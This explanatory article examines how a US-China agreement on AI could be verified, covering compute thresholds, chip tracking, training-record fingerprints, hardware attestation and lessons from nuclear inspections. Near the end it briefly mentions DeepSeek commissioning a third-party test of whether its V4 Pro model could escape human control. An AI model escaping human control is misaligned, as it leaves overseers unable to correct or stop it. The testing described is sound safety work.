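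Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no major military operation should start without a human. A general who ordered an attack and left the AI to choose every target would keep the second promise but break the first. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell which promise the presidents made.

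Xi and President Joe Biden had put a narrower promise in writing two years earlier. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in November 2024 that both governments' accounts of the leaders' meeting in Peru affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But a written promise doesn't show whether anyone is keeping it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons without providing for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a vast germ weapons programme, whose scale Western governments began to grasp only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

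Governments have even less reason than companies to take each other's word, because no regulator can fine a major power and cheating may bring a military advantage. They also face the same problem as two developers that would both rather slow down. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that countries may refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see their rivals doing the same.

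### What an agreement could make checkable

The promise Bessent described would be among the hardest to verify. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, and the difference may be a software setting that nobody can see from outside. Limits on building AI are easier to check, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. A training run lasting 100 days would therefore need approximately:

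| Size of training run (operations) | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Newer chips do the same work with fewer units and less power, but the largest run in the table still needs a site that uses as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes, while the smallest could run on the power supply of a large office building. Stricter limits require more intrusive inspections. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would ban training above 10^24 operations and therefore require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

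Better algorithms make any fixed limit on training compute less useful over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need an eighth as many in two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities constant, and the forbidden runs would become smaller and harder to detect. Inspectors can count a government's chips, but they can't learn from the count how efficient its algorithms are or what it intends to do with the chips.

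States could also agree to test models before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of models, security and governance above a computing threshold and allow a network of national AI safety institutes to pause development. National testing bodies have the necessary skills, but each belongs to one of the parties, so an American institute's finding about a Chinese model would convince few Chinese officials. An AAL-4 audit might be more persuasive because its teams are chosen separately.

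### Counting chips and visiting data centres

To verify a limit on AI training, inspectors first need to know where the chips are. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking chips now, because those already in use lack features that would make them traceable later. Large computing providers would report the locations of their data centres, and inspections would help confirm the reports. Governments could offer universities and small companies tax incentives to move their chips into large data centres, which would leave fewer places to inspect. The report advises against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where governments would be least willing to admit foreign inspectors.

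AI chips are easier to count because their supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. But Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. A count that relied on Western sales records would miss more of China's chips each year.

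Outsiders can find the largest sites without anyone's permission. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the power of big data centres, based on satellite pictures, building permits and the size of the cooling equipment. An on-site inspector could check the chips' serial numbers against the declared list and examine how the chips are connected, since a large training run needs very fast links between them. None of this requires new technology, but inspections require a government willing to admit inspectors. However, counting chips shows only how much a state could train, and states that want to keep using their chips for ordinary business would need a way to show what they had been used for.

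### Training records that inspectors can check later

In the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify an agreement on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of its training, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model. An inspector would later pick a chip, look for its fingerprint in the developer's record, and rerun a short stretch of training from that point to check the record. A fingerprint with no match would suggest an undeclared training run.

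Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a share f of a country's chips and inspectors examined n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one that took part is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. Examining 300 chips gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would have to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. The calculation assumes that every chip is on the list, so checking chips' records works only alongside a reliable count of the chips.

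Researchers have since built parts of this scheme. In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud showed how to test whether a developer trained a model on the data it declared, partly by using models' tendency to do better on material they have just seen. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest rerun may not match the original exactly. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh solved this problem in 2024 for a language model with 117 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Frontier models are thousands of times larger and spread across far more chips.

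### Hardware that reports how it is used

Nvidia's H100 chip can already produce a signed statement of which internal software it is running, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its signals. Neither feature lets an inspector measure the size of a training run. Both also require trust in the manufacturer, and there is little trust between the United States and China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied this, but a feature that reports a chip's activity to foreigners is close to what the regulator feared. American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip.

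*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND report, describes six largely independent approaches for sites with thousands of advanced chips, intended to reduce dependence on any one manufacturer. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Both governments could help design an attached device and take apart samples of it, which is much harder with a chip that has tens of billions of transistors. Employees might reveal a forbidden project even if the equipment failed.

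### How soon it could work and what it might cost

The main reports agree that verification is feasible but differ on how ready it is. The Oxford group's report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), found that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The RAND report found that states could "eventually" verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested. These findings are compatible, because states could count chips and inspect buildings now but would have to wait for tools that protect their secrets. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, so they are not entirely independent.

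Nuclear inspections give a rough idea of the running costs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, spends around €150 million a year from its regular budget on these checks and covers more than 1,300 sites. Large AI data centres are fewer but much more expensive. Monitoring equipment that added 1 per cent to the cost of a $30 billion data centre would cost $300 million. Governments already spending on this scale could afford it. Time is the greater constraint, since equipment that takes three years to develop and install would arrive several generations of models later.

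### American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the usual example of rivals accepting close inspection. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. At first, each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors also monitored a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, from outside, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

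The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made a permitted one, the SS-25, with a similar first stage. The INF Treaty let American inspectors measure large objects leaving the factory and X-ray some of them, but not go inside. Inspectors of a data centre might likewise monitor the cables that enter and leave it without seeing the models. However, inspectors could watch a missile being crushed, whereas nobody can prove that a government has deleted its last copy of a model. An AI agreement therefore has to prevent forbidden training or catch it early.

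The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had found what it considered a violation without help from inspectors, but this did not bring Russia back into compliance.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Under agreements that date from the early 1970s, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure it, seal it and check the records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect within a month if that much readily usable plutonium goes missing.

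After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had regularly visited. Its inspectors had checked the declared material there correctly, but in practice they looked only at what Iraq had declared.

The IAEA then began to use satellite images, intelligence from member states and dust samples, which can contain traces of undeclared work. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary model agreement from 1997, gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, sometimes at a few hours' notice. The agency's new methods had their first major success in North Korea, where samples in 1992 contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had produced. But when the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced it would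 leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers how each of the agency's methods could apply to AI. The lesson from Iraq applies directly, because inspectors who may count chips only at declared data centres could miss an undeclared one nearby. The dust samples have no obvious equivalent, since a finished computation leaves no physical residue, which makes stored training records more important. As recognised nuclear powers, the United States and China accept IAEA inspections only at sites they volunteer, so an AI agreement would require more of both than they have ever accepted from the agency.

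### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise may also see enough to help a rival attack that state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this explains why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when both would gain. The fear is reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Data centres are especially sensitive to inspect because a single building may hold hospital records, military software and a company's most valuable model.

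Nuclear scientists faced a similar problem with warheads, whose design no government will show to a rival. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would measure a hidden object and show only a green or red light. The light would indicate whether the object had agreed properties, such as containing more than a certain amount of plutonium. Engineers built prototypes, but the governments never used them for routine inspections. Each side had to be sure that the device did not leak secrets and that the other side had not rigged the light.

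For AI, the equivalent could be a small data centre that both governments had helped to build and guard. The developer would bring its records there, the machines would rerun parts of the training, and only the verdict would leave the building. Both governments would still have to trust the equipment, but it would be a few hundred machines instead of hundreds of thousands.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need for such a building. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its input data. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for the training of an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. A verifier could check a proof in about an eighth of a second, but producing it took 15 minutes for a single training step on 16 images. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of far larger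 steps, so the method would have to become much faster before a treaty could depend on it.

### Whether rough verification would be enough

Arms control has never required certainty that the other side is complying. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, set the standard that many American officials used for the INF Treaty. Verification had to detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. The earlier 1972 agreement limiting long-range missiles had no on-site inspections. Each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's.

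Several weak checks may be enough to verify an AI agreement between rival states. Suppose intelligence and inspections together have only a 20 per cent chance each month of exposing a forbidden project. Over a year, the chance of exposure would be 93 per cent (1 − 0.8¹²). But a project that finished in three months would have about an even chance of going undetected. Such checks are therefore better suited to detecting the construction of large data centres, which usually takes more than a year, than to detecting a single training run in an existing one.

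The value of verification also depends on what happens after a violation is detected. For a state, the penalty F in the deterrence condition is mostly the loss of the agreement, because its rival would stop complying too. That loss is serious if both sides fear an accident with advanced AI. But a government that believes a lead of a few months would bring lasting dominance may accept the loss, in which case better monitoring would not deter it.

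Days before Xi visited Washington in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Safety* that they expected him and Trump to agree on little. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The newsletter Amodo is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification tools would let both countries slow down without trusting each other naively. The tools would remove one excuse for refusing an agreement, but a government that wants to win the AI race has other reasons to refuse.

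Thorbecke thinks each side's self-interest will achieve more than a formal accord. Chinese companies have recently begun to accept outside tests. Tencent published independent evaluations of its Hy4 model, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. If companies in both countries published such tests, researchers could compare methods and repeat some of the results without a treaty, but they would learn nothing about the models that either government keeps secret.

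Imperfect checks also produce false alarms. If each of 200 data centres had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly appearing to break the rules in any month, the two governments would have about two disputes a month to settle. The INF Treaty created a standing commission for such questions. At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Officials could use it to ask about a suspicious site before accusing anyone, although the answer would be of little use unless they could also inspect the site.
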